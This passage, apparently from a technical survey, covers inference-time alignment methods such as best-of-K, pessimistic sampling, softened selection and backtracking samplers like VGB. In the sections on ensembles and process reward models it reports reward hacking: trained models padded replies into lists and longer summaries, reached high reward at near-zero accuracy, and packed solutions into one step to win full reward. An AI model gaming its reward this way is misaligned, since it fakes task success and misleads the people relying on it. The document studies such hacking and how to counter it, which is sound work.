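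Averaging did not remove errors that all the scorers shared. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this most clearly under reinforcement learning, which changed the text much more than best-of-$K$ did. When they trained a chatbot to be helpful, using an ensemble to score its replies, about half of the replies became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length. Every scorer in the ensemble rated these changes favourably, so the problem could not be detected by looking for disagreement between scorers.

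Separate pretraining runs also take a lot of compute. Later methods surveyed in *UMM-RM* (2025) use less by putting several scoring layers on one shared network, or by averaging the weights of several scorers into one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) instead calibrates how much each model in an ensemble counts, and reports less over-optimisation on mathematics and on questions about images.

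### Why more samples can hurt, and a cautious alternative

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much harm an inaccurate scorer can do. It measures the scorer's error by $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between the learned and true reward on the base model's responses. Best-of-$K$ can choose a response only if it is among the $K$ samples, so it makes no response more than $K$ times as likely as the base model does. The mean squared error on the chosen responses is therefore at most $K\varepsilon^2$, and the root-mean-square error at most $\sqrt{K}\,\varepsilon$.

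This gives a trade-off. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-$K$ falls short of a good comparison distribution by at most

$$\frac{C}{K} + \sqrt{K}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ measures how much likelier the comparison distribution makes its own responses than the base model does. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good response available. The second grows as they give the scorer more chances to be wrong. The best choice of $K$ leaves a shortfall that scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$K$ cannot do better in general. The limit for any method is proportional to $\varepsilon$ itself. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with everything else ignored, that is the difference between 0.046 and 0.01.

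A small example shows how a scorer that is accurate on average can fail. Suppose the quality of the base model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer rates them all exactly, except that one response in 400 is worthless and gets a perfect 1. The scorer's root-mean-square error is only 0.05. Best-of-16 picks a worthless response 4% of the time, and the average quality of its picks is 0.90. With 100 samples the average falls to 0.77, with 400 to 0.37, and with 2,000 to 0.01, because that many samples almost always include a worthless response.

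The alternative from Huang and colleagues, called inference-time pessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\gamma}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\gamma$ controls how selective the method is. The method works in three steps:

1. Sample many responses and find the threshold $c$ at which the weights average 1.
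2. Go through a set of samples, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
3. If none is accepted, return an ordinary sample.

Responses that score below $c$ get zero weight, and above $c$ the weight grows only linearly with the score. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than about $1/\gamma$ times as likely, however many samples the method draws. In the example with worthless responses, $\gamma = 0.02$ limits the increase to a factor of about 10. Worthless responses then make up 2.5% of the output, and the average quality is 0.91 whether the method draws a thousand samples or a million.

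A well-tuned best-of-$K$, with $K = 19$, can do equally well here. The cautious method's advantage is that extra compute does no harm. A developer still has to choose $\gamma$, and a value of 0.0001 would lower the average quality to 0.70. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\gamma$, the shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which matches the limit for any method. The right $\gamma$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which the developer may not know.

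They tested both methods on GSM8K with four reward models, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the base model. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the unguided model, with margins of error of about 1 point.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
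| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Only the smallest reward model made best-of-$K$ worse than no selection. With the two largest, best-of-$K$ was not visibly worse than the cautious method, even with more than 8,000 samples. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ but left $K$ at its maximum. On MATH, and on the mathematics and chemistry questions of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, most differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong answers are an easy case for best-of-$K$, and that grading whole proofs would show larger differences between the methods.

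The theory also depends on using the scorer's average squared error on the base model's text, a measure that Huang and colleagues say may be too conservative. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) re-examines that measure and the use of average reward to judge success.

### Softened best-of-$K$

A simpler way to weaken selection is to pick one of the $K$ responses at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda \hat r)$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary sampling, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches best-of-$K$. If $K$ grows while $\lambda$ stays fixed, the distribution of the output approaches the base model's distribution reweighted by $\exp(\lambda \hat r)$, which is the usual target distribution with the learned reward in place of the true one.

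*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for choosing $\lambda$. It looks for the value at which score and true quality are uncorrelated among the responses the sampler picks. Raising $\lambda$ improves true quality as long as higher-scored responses in that group are still better on average, and lowers it once they are worse. HedgeTune can also tune $K$ in ordinary best-of-$K$. It needs true scores for a sample of responses, which a developer might get from a stronger but slower judge.

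In one of their experiments, the scorer was exact except for the top 5% of responses, where they reversed the relationship between score and quality. From about 50 samples onward, softened selection with a tuned $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-$K$. In a more realistic test, they trained scorers with 44 million parameters to imitate a larger reward model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the training labels. Tuning either $\lambda$ or $K$ avoided the decline. When the scorer was misleading from the start, $\lambda = 0$ worked best.

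Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as selection strengthens, but the theorem needs a further condition. Without it, a developer who finds a peak cannot safely stop looking. Suppose the top 0.01% of responses by score are good, the next 0.99% are bad, the next 49% are good and the bottom half are bad. Best-of-$K$ then picks a good response 49% of the time at $K = 1$, 92% at $K = 5$, 6% at $K = 500$ and 63% at $K = 10{,}000$, so quality changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-$K$ if average quality rises and then falls just once from the bottom of the scorer's ranking to the top.

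### Resampling against weak tests

Programmers often have a pass-or-fail check instead of a graded score. A model writes code until an attempt passes a set of tests, then returns that attempt. If wrong code never passes the tests, retrying can only help. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when wrong code sometimes passes.

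If an attempt is correct with probability $p$, and wrong but passing with probability $f$, the first attempt to pass is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+f}.$$

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. A model that writes correct code 20% of the time and wrong code that passes 5% of the time can never be more than 80% accurate on that task, however many times it tries. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate.

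Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used each set's basic tests to accept solutions, then judged those solutions with much more thorough extended tests. Weaker models produced a larger share of solutions that passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. Several of the weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

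Over a mixed set of tasks, the share of passing solutions that are wrong also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an 80% chance that each attempt is correct and no false passes. The other half are hard, with a 1% chance that each attempt is correct and a 2% chance that it passes falsely. Nearly all the easy tasks are solved within five attempts, so later passes come almost entirely from hard tasks, where two out of three passes are wrong.

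If a correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, the best policy in this example is to stop after two attempts, and making 100 attempts is worse than making none. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar limit with real models. At the same ratio of penalty to reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. This limit depends on the penalty for wrong solutions. Without one, further attempts still help by adding correct solutions.

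Resampling accepts any solution that passes the tests, so it does not favour those with the most misleading test results. Its accuracy on a single task therefore levels off, whereas the quality of best-of-$K$ can collapse.

### Optimising in many small steps

Over-optimisation can be severe with process reward models, which score individual steps. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), language models trained against them by reinforcement learning earned rewards above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed near zero. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the reward was the fraction of steps marked correct, and models learned to pack a whole solution into one step so that one correct mark earned the full reward. Both results come from training, which can optimise against a scorer much harder than guidance during generation can. Joo and Klabjan note that when guidance exploits a process reward model, the model's errors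 also determine which partial solutions get further compute.

Guidance at every step can optimise heavily even when little text is generated. Choosing the best of 4 blocks 16 times in a row has a divergence bound of about 10 nats, the same as choosing the best of tens of thousands of complete responses. That is well past the peak of the illustrative curve above. The curve describes best-of-$K$ and may not apply exactly to repeated block selection, but a developer who thinks of $K = 4$ as mild selection could easily go past the peak.

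Choosing between shorter pieces of text also selects more for noise. In the earlier noise model with $\sigma = 3s$, 93% of the winner's advantage in score is real when the sampler chooses between complete 128-token responses, but only 10% when it chooses between single tokens.

For rare, gross errors, however, blockwise sampling can do better than best-of-n. Choosing the better of two blocks 52 times has the same bound on divergence as best-of-60,000. Suppose one candidate in 400, whether a block or a full response, gets the top score but ruins the text. The blockwise sampler draws only 104 candidates and has a 23% chance of including one of these, while best-of-60,000 is certain to include one.

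Token-wise guidance loses this protection if it scores the whole vocabulary, because any overrated token can then be chosen at any position. If the base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the scorer overrates it by a factor of 1,000, the token would appear at about one position in 1,000, or in 18% of 200-token responses. Scoring only the base model's 200 most likely tokens, as Yang and Klein did for speed, would usually exclude it.

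Equal divergence does not mean equal over-optimisation, so a better test is to compare the learned score with an independent judgement as guidance gets stronger. The earlier experiments with two reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness came close to this. With both objectives weighted equally, 16-token blocks scored much higher than best-of-16 on reward but barely higher in GPT-4o's judgement. Most of the extra reward apparently came from features that raised the reward models' scores but not GPT-4o's.

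## Letting the sampler go back

Token-wise guidance, blockwise selection and beam search don't revise text once they have accepted it. But a learned scorer often detects a mistake only a few tokens later, when its consequences appear in the text. A sampler that can erase tokens can still go back and remove the mistake.

Botta and colleagues measured how much erasing can help. They trained a small transformer on balanced strings of 32 brackets, then gave it openings of 25 to 31 brackets that were unlike its training data. They collected 441 failed completions and cut each one just before the first wrong bracket. All of these prefixes still had a correct completion, but the model found one only 33.1% of the time when it tried again. Erasing one more bracket before continuing raised this to 36.6%, erasing two raised it to 43.8%, four to 59.1% and eight to 79.0%.

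The wrong bracket was therefore only part of the problem, because the model had already reached a position from which it usually fails. But the figure for erasing eight brackets overstates the benefit of going back. The openings had at least 25 of the 32 brackets, so erasing eight always also removed part of the unusual opening. A sampler could not erase part of a user's prompt.

### When to go back, and how far

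Botta and colleagues knew where the mistakes were in this test. To find mistakes during generation, they trained a verifier with a single linear layer on 792 strings. The verifier uses the language model's internal state to estimate whether the text so far is correct, and it classified 93% of held-out strings correctly.

Botta and colleagues' sampler runs the verifier after every token. When the verifier rejects the text, the sampler erases the last $B$ tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely tokens, and returns to ordinary sampling. It can do this at most $Q$ times per response. They use the most likely tokens because they suspect that unusual prefixes cause many of the mistakes.

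On the error-prone prefixes, one erasure of two tokens raised accuracy from 33.1% to 42.1%, and one of six tokens raised it to 60.4%. Allowing up to four erasures of six tokens each raised it to 92.1%. On 10,000 new openings, most of which the model already completed correctly, up to four erasures of four tokens each cut failures from 462 to 200. When the model sampled only from its most likely tokens, a common precaution, the erasures cut failures from 240 to 179.

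The gain was less certain on a more realistic task. Botta and colleagues had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write test cases for a Python function, and measured the distinct correct ones as a share of the number requested. The share was 71.4% with backtracking (standard error 1.1 points) and 66.0% with the best settings without it (standard error 4.2 points), so the difference could be chance. Backtracking with a verifier that gave random scores reached 66.3%.

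The results also depended on when the sampler went back. Erasing whenever the verifier's score fell below 0.5 gave 67.6%, while waiting until it fell below 0.1 gave the 71.4%. The sampler could erase only four times in up to 384 tokens, so a few false alarms could use up its erasures. Deeper verifiers were slightly more accurate on held-out text but did not improve the output.

*LogicTrack* (2026) describes a heuristic that goes back one reasoning step. A formal logic solver helps score each step. If a step fails, the language model rewrites it from the last verified prefix, using a short description of what went wrong. The distance to go back is therefore fixed, but the method relies on each mistake being detected in the step that contains it.

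### A random walk over prefixes

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler called VGB, which has no threshold, fixed erasing distance or quota. The base model's probabilities and the learned scores determine how likely it is to erase a token. One can picture all the possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty response at the root and the finished responses at the tips. VGB takes a random walk on this tree:

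1. If the true final score is available, use it instead of the learned score for finished responses.
2. Start with an empty response.
3. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise, give a weight to each possible move from the current prefix $y_{1:h}$. Erasing the last token has weight $\hat V(x, y_{1:h})$, and adding a token $z$ has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{1:h})\,\hat V(x, y_{1:h}, z)$. Draw a move with probability proportional to its weight.
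4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times, then return the current text if it is finished. If it is not, run the whole procedure again.

The sampler can't erase a token from an empty response or add one to a finished response. The weights for adding tokens are the same as in token-wise guidance, so the only real change is the option to erase. The pauses are a technical device that makes the walk settle into a stable distribution.

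Suppose the current prefix has a score of 0.6, and the base model would add token A with probability 0.7 or token B with probability 0.3. The scorer gives the prefix a score of 0.1 with A added and 0.2 with B added. The weights are then $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ for adding A, $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ for adding B, and 0.6 for erasing the last token. If the sampler moves, it erases the last token with probability $0.6/0.73$, or 82%, whereas token-wise guidance would have to add A or B.

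VGB therefore compares a prefix's score with the average score of its extensions. A lower average suggests that the scorer overrated the prefix, and makes erasing more likely. The scorer that is right one token late, which did not help token-wise guidance, does help VGB. Partway through a response, VGB erases a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41. On the parity task, where the idealised scorer cannot detect a wrong token until the next position, VGB always erases that token because its only extension scores zero.

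If the scorer is consistent, the two sides of the comparison are equal, so the sampler erases text exactly half the time, even when the scores are perfect and the text is good.

### Why errors at unfinished prefixes cancel

To see what the walk converges to, multiply all the weights at a prefix $u$ by the base model's probability of writing $u$. This changes nothing, because all the moves from $u$ share the factor. But now the moves between $u$ and a one-token extension $v$ have the same weight in both directions:

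$$w(u,v) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x)\,\hat V(x,v).$$

Let $W(u)$ be the total weight of all the moves from $u$, so the sampler moves from $u$ to $v$ with probability $w(u,v)/W(u)$. Imagine many independent walks, with the number at each prefix proportional to $W$. The number moving from $u$ to $v$ is then proportional to

$$W(u) \times \frac{w(u,v)}{W(u)} = w(u,v),$$

and the number moving from $v$ to $u$ is proportional to the same quantity. The traffic between every pair of neighbours balances, so the overall distribution does not change. This condition is called detailed balance. The pauses scale down the traffic equally in both directions, and they ensure that the walk approaches this distribution from any starting point.

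The only possible move from a finished response $y$ is to erase its last token, so its total weight is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\hat V(x,y)$. If the sampler uses the true score for finished text, this equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\tau(x,y)$, which is proportional to the target distribution. The scores of unfinished prefixes do not appear in this weight, so they affect how often the walk visits those prefixes and how long it takes to settle, but not the relative frequencies of finished responses.

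In the letter task, the scorer's 10% error makes the sampler add *a* too often. But partway through a response, the sampler also erases the last letter 51.2% of the time if it is *a* and 48.8% of the time if it is *b*. Over a long walk, these two biases cancel.

### How long the walk takes

With an exact scorer, the sampler is equally likely to add or erase a token, so the text's length changes like a running total of coin flips. Starting from an empty text, it takes $H^2$ moves on average to reach length $H$ for the first time, or 10,000 moves for a 100-token response.

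The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues shows that an inexact scorer need not make this much worse. It assumes the ratio bound for unfinished text and the true score for finished responses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps the walk needs is then proportional to

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed total variation distance between its finished responses and the target distribution.

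The scorer's error increases the time needed but does not limit the accuracy. A scorer that is wrong by up to a factor of two at every prefix multiplies the bound on that time by 16, regardless of the text's length. In the letter task, token-wise guidance needs $\varepsilon$ well below $1/\sqrt H$ to stay close to the target.

After that many steps, the walk may be at an unfinished prefix. The theorem guarantees a finished response with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)H)$, so the sampler may need a number of restarts proportional to $H$, which raises the total to about $H^3$ steps. Making the walk pause longer at finished responses brings the total back to about $H^2$, and Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that algorithms of this kind can't do better.

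A second theorem doesn't require the true final score. It also relaxes the ratio bound, requiring only that the ratio and its inverse each average at most $1+\varepsilon$ over text from the target distribution. Its guarantee is weaker, since for all but a fraction $\delta$ of the target's responses, VGB's probability can be too small by a factor of at most $48H(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that factor is about 58,000. The bound on the number of steps grows as $H^5$.

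Even this loose guarantee rules out exponential growth in the error. In the letter task with 20,000 letters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, token-wise guidance makes at least half of the target's responses over 7 billion times too rare, while the theorem limits that factor to about 2.3 million for VGB at $\delta = 0.5$. If someone can check finished answers, drawing a number of VGB samples proportional to $H$ and keeping the best gives an expected reward close to the target's.

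VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. Their walk covers the case where the base model chooses uniformly and the score is pass or fail. In that case, a prefix's value is the share of its completions that pass, so estimating values amounts to counting solutions. Sinclair and Jerrum used the walk to show that approximate counting is enough to sample solutions almost uniformly. An earlier method built solutions one piece at a time without going back, and it amplified the counting errors, much as token-wise guidance amplifies the scorer's errors.

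### Tests of VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB as soon as it first completes a response. This saves time, but they acknowledge that it can bias the output, and their theorems do not cover stopping this way.

With the scorer described above, the bias in the letter task is small. We can calculate where the walk first finishes by treating the tree as an electrical network, with the move weights as conductances. With exact final scores, the last letter is unbiased, the one before it is *a* 51.2% of the time, and the one before that 50.8%. The bias keeps shrinking towards the start because the sampler usually rewrites early letters many times before it finishes. The total variation distance stays below 0.02 at any length, whereas under token-wise guidance it approaches 1.

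The experiments on this task used only 5 to 10 letters and scorers trained on 500 to 10,000 samples. VGB's output had a lower KL divergence from the target than the output of token-wise guidance, and its advantage grew with length. The number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length when training data was plentiful, but could grow considerably faster when it was scarce.

For bracket strings, they compared the positions of the opening brackets with those in correct text from the base model. Averaged over 12 unusual openings, the error was 0.25 for VGB and 0.39 for token-wise guidance. VGB took about 416 steps per completion. Sampling whole completions until one was correct has no bias and took about 604 steps, so VGB saved only about a third of the steps on strings this short.

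They also repeated the Python task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, and responses of 32 tokens. They compared the lengths of the lists in the test cases with those in correct samples from the base model. The error was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for token-wise guidance. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and the share of distinct test cases.

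VGB's outputs on this task were also more accurate, but only when the scorer used an average of the language model's internal states over the response. The advantage disappeared when the scorer used only the state at the last token. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this state mostly reflects recent tokens. If an earlier mistake no longer affects the score, it doesn't make the sampler more likely to go back.

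The last task was to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", which the same base model managed 6 times in 10,000. A fixed rule replaced the trained scorer. It gave zero to any prefix containing an "e" and $\alpha^{H-h}$ to any other prefix, where $\alpha$ is a rough guess at the chance that the next token is acceptable. With these scores, token-wise guidance only forbids tokens containing "e", which can force the model into odd text, such as a story about "two hamburgars".

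VGB can escape such dead ends by erasing the last token. If the base model gives acceptable next tokens a total probability of $p$, VGB erases with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+p)$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, this is 25% when $p = 0.9$ and 86% when $p = 0.05$. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from token-wise guidance across a broad range of $\alpha$, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. When Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the test with 16-token responses, token-wise guidance once got stuck and needed 148,251 steps.

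### Particle methods and later scores

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that particle methods can match VGB's guarantees, using the ratio of new to previous score as each particle's weight. With $N$ particles, the total variation distance from the target is at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\,(1+\chi^2)}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token, and $\chi^2$ measures the scorer's error on average instead of in the worst case. Keeping the distance fixed takes a number of particles proportional to $H^2$ and total work proportional to $H^3$. But the sampler can extend all the particles in parallel, so the running time grows only with $H$, while VGB needs at least about $H^2$ moves in sequence.

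They also prove that, for long enough responses, methods that choose the surviving prefixes without using later scores need more and more particles, even if the scorer is always within a constant factor of the truth. VGB keeps only one prefix at a time, but can revise it using later scores. The proven minimum grows very slowly with response length $H$, as $\log H/(4\log\log H)$, and is only about one particle at 10,000 tokens, so this result is not yet a practical argument for going back.

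Accurate sampling may also be the wrong goal for mathematics problems. On ten MATH problems, Golowich and colleagues made the process reward model's scores more or less extreme. More extreme scores often moved the method's intermediate distributions further from the target but produced more correct answers. The researchers suggest that more extreme scores remove more wrong solutions but also some correct ones.

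*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) places VGB in a broader class of random walks, which it calls Markov chains with rewinding. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) combines particles with a Metropolis–Hastings step that proposes changes to a sample and accepts or rejects them with the help of trial continuations. It reports that this method outperformed all the other decoding methods it tested on three 7-billion-parameter models.

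### Keeping earlier prefixes available

A sampler can store old prefixes and jump back to any of them instead of erasing one token at a time. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) do this with solution steps in *Beyond the Frontier*. In each round, the sampler selects prefixes from a pool, extends them by one step, scores the new prefixes with a process reward model, and adds them to the pool. With eight new prefixes per round, the pool never holds the whole tree.

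The sampler can't go back by simply choosing the highest-scored prefixes from the pool, because the prefixes it chose last time are still there and still score higher than the older ones it passed over. Tran and colleagues call these previously chosen prefixes blockers. Their first method, Subpool Selection, chooses the highest-scored prefixes from a random subset of the pool, and the subset is larger when the average score is higher.

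Suppose the pool holds 40 prefixes and a good one ranks 15th by score. Choosing the top eight from the whole pool always misses it. Subpool Selection draws 24 prefixes at random and chooses the top eight of those, which include the good one about 18% of the time. If it isn't chosen, it can still be chosen in the next round.

The second method, Power Backtrack SMC, is a particle method that samples from both old and new prefixes. It raises the scores to a power to sharpen the differences between them, and corrects the weights for this mixture of prefixes. Tran and colleagues prove that as the number of particles grows, the method converges to a distribution defined by the powered scores. That distribution differs from $\pi^*$, and their main experiments extend only eight prefixes per round.

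The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of math problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. "New prefixes" is the number of prefixes the sampler generates per round or, for best-of-$K$, the number of complete solutions.

| Method | New prefixes | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$K$ | 32 | 52.6 | 24,865 |
| Beam search | 32 | 52.1 | 35,254 |
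| Powered particle method, no old prefixes | 16 | 51.1 | 17,358 |
| Power Backtrack SMC | 8 | 53.8 | 17,266 |
| Highest scores in the whole pool | 8 | 51.6 | 18,497 |
| Subpool Selection | 8 | 54.7 | 16,314 |

The clearest evidence for going back comes from comparing the two powered particle methods. They use the same scorer and almost the same number of tokens, but the one with access to old prefixes scores 2.7 points higher. The gain appears on all four sets, although on the 2024 AIME it is one problem out of 30. Comparisons with beam search are less direct because beam search ran with four times as many new prefixes. Tran and colleagues therefore also varied this number on MATH, and their methods still had the better trade-off between accuracy and tokens.

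Token counts leave out some of the computation needed to jump back. A language model normally keeps its intermediate calculations for the text it is extending. Tran and colleagues save memory by storing old prefixes only as text, so the model has to process a prefix again before extending it. Their methods still compared well in running time. They cite VGB as closely related work but do not compare their methods with it.

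### The cost compared with longer blocks

Longer blocks and backtracking both let the scorer evaluate more text before the sampler commits to it, but the computation they need grows differently. In the letter task with 1,000 letters, blocks of 20 left a total variation distance of 0.13 and took about 3.5 million letters from the base model. VGB, stopping at its first finished response, takes about a million moves and keeps the distance below 0.02. Even two blocks of 500 letters would leave a distance of 0.024, and finding acceptable blocks of that length would be infeasible. But if a distance of 0.19 is good enough, blocks of ten need only about 60,000 letters.

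The bracket experiment allows a direct comparison with trained scorers. These results are for the single opening used in the earlier comparison of block lengths, where the samplers did not have the true final score. A step is one move for VGB and one token from the base model for the other methods.

| Method | Steps | Correct (%) | Different correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-wise guidance | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
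| Single tokens, keep the top of 8 | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| 8-token blocks, draw from 32 | 544 | 69.3 | 132 |
| 8-token blocks, keep the top of 32 | 544 | 89.9 | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

VGB is the only method without momentum that exceeds 90% accuracy while producing more than 100 different strings. Someone who needs just one correct string would do better choosing the top of eight candidates for each token, which takes about a third as many steps.

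Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by a factor of five on this opening. But across the 12 openings in the bracket-position test, VGB with momentum matched the target no better than token-wise guidance.

Step counts also don't measure how much work each method does. At each step, VGB needs scores for up to eight possible next symbols, which comes to about 3,100 scores per response if it reuses none. Choosing among 8-token blocks takes three decisions with 32 candidates each, or 96 scores. The base model can write the 32 candidates in parallel, but VGB has to make its moves in sequence because each depends on the one before.

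Combining the two approaches, so that each move adds or erases a whole block, would reduce the number of moves, although Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB only with single tokens. With an exact scorer, a 1,000-token solution would take about a million moves token by token, but only about 400 if the sampler treated it as 20 steps of 50 tokens. If the sampler drew eight candidate steps at every move, it would still generate up to 160,000 tokens, 160 times the length of the solution. Subpool Selection, which jumps straight to a stored prefix, generated about 21 times as much text as a single solution.
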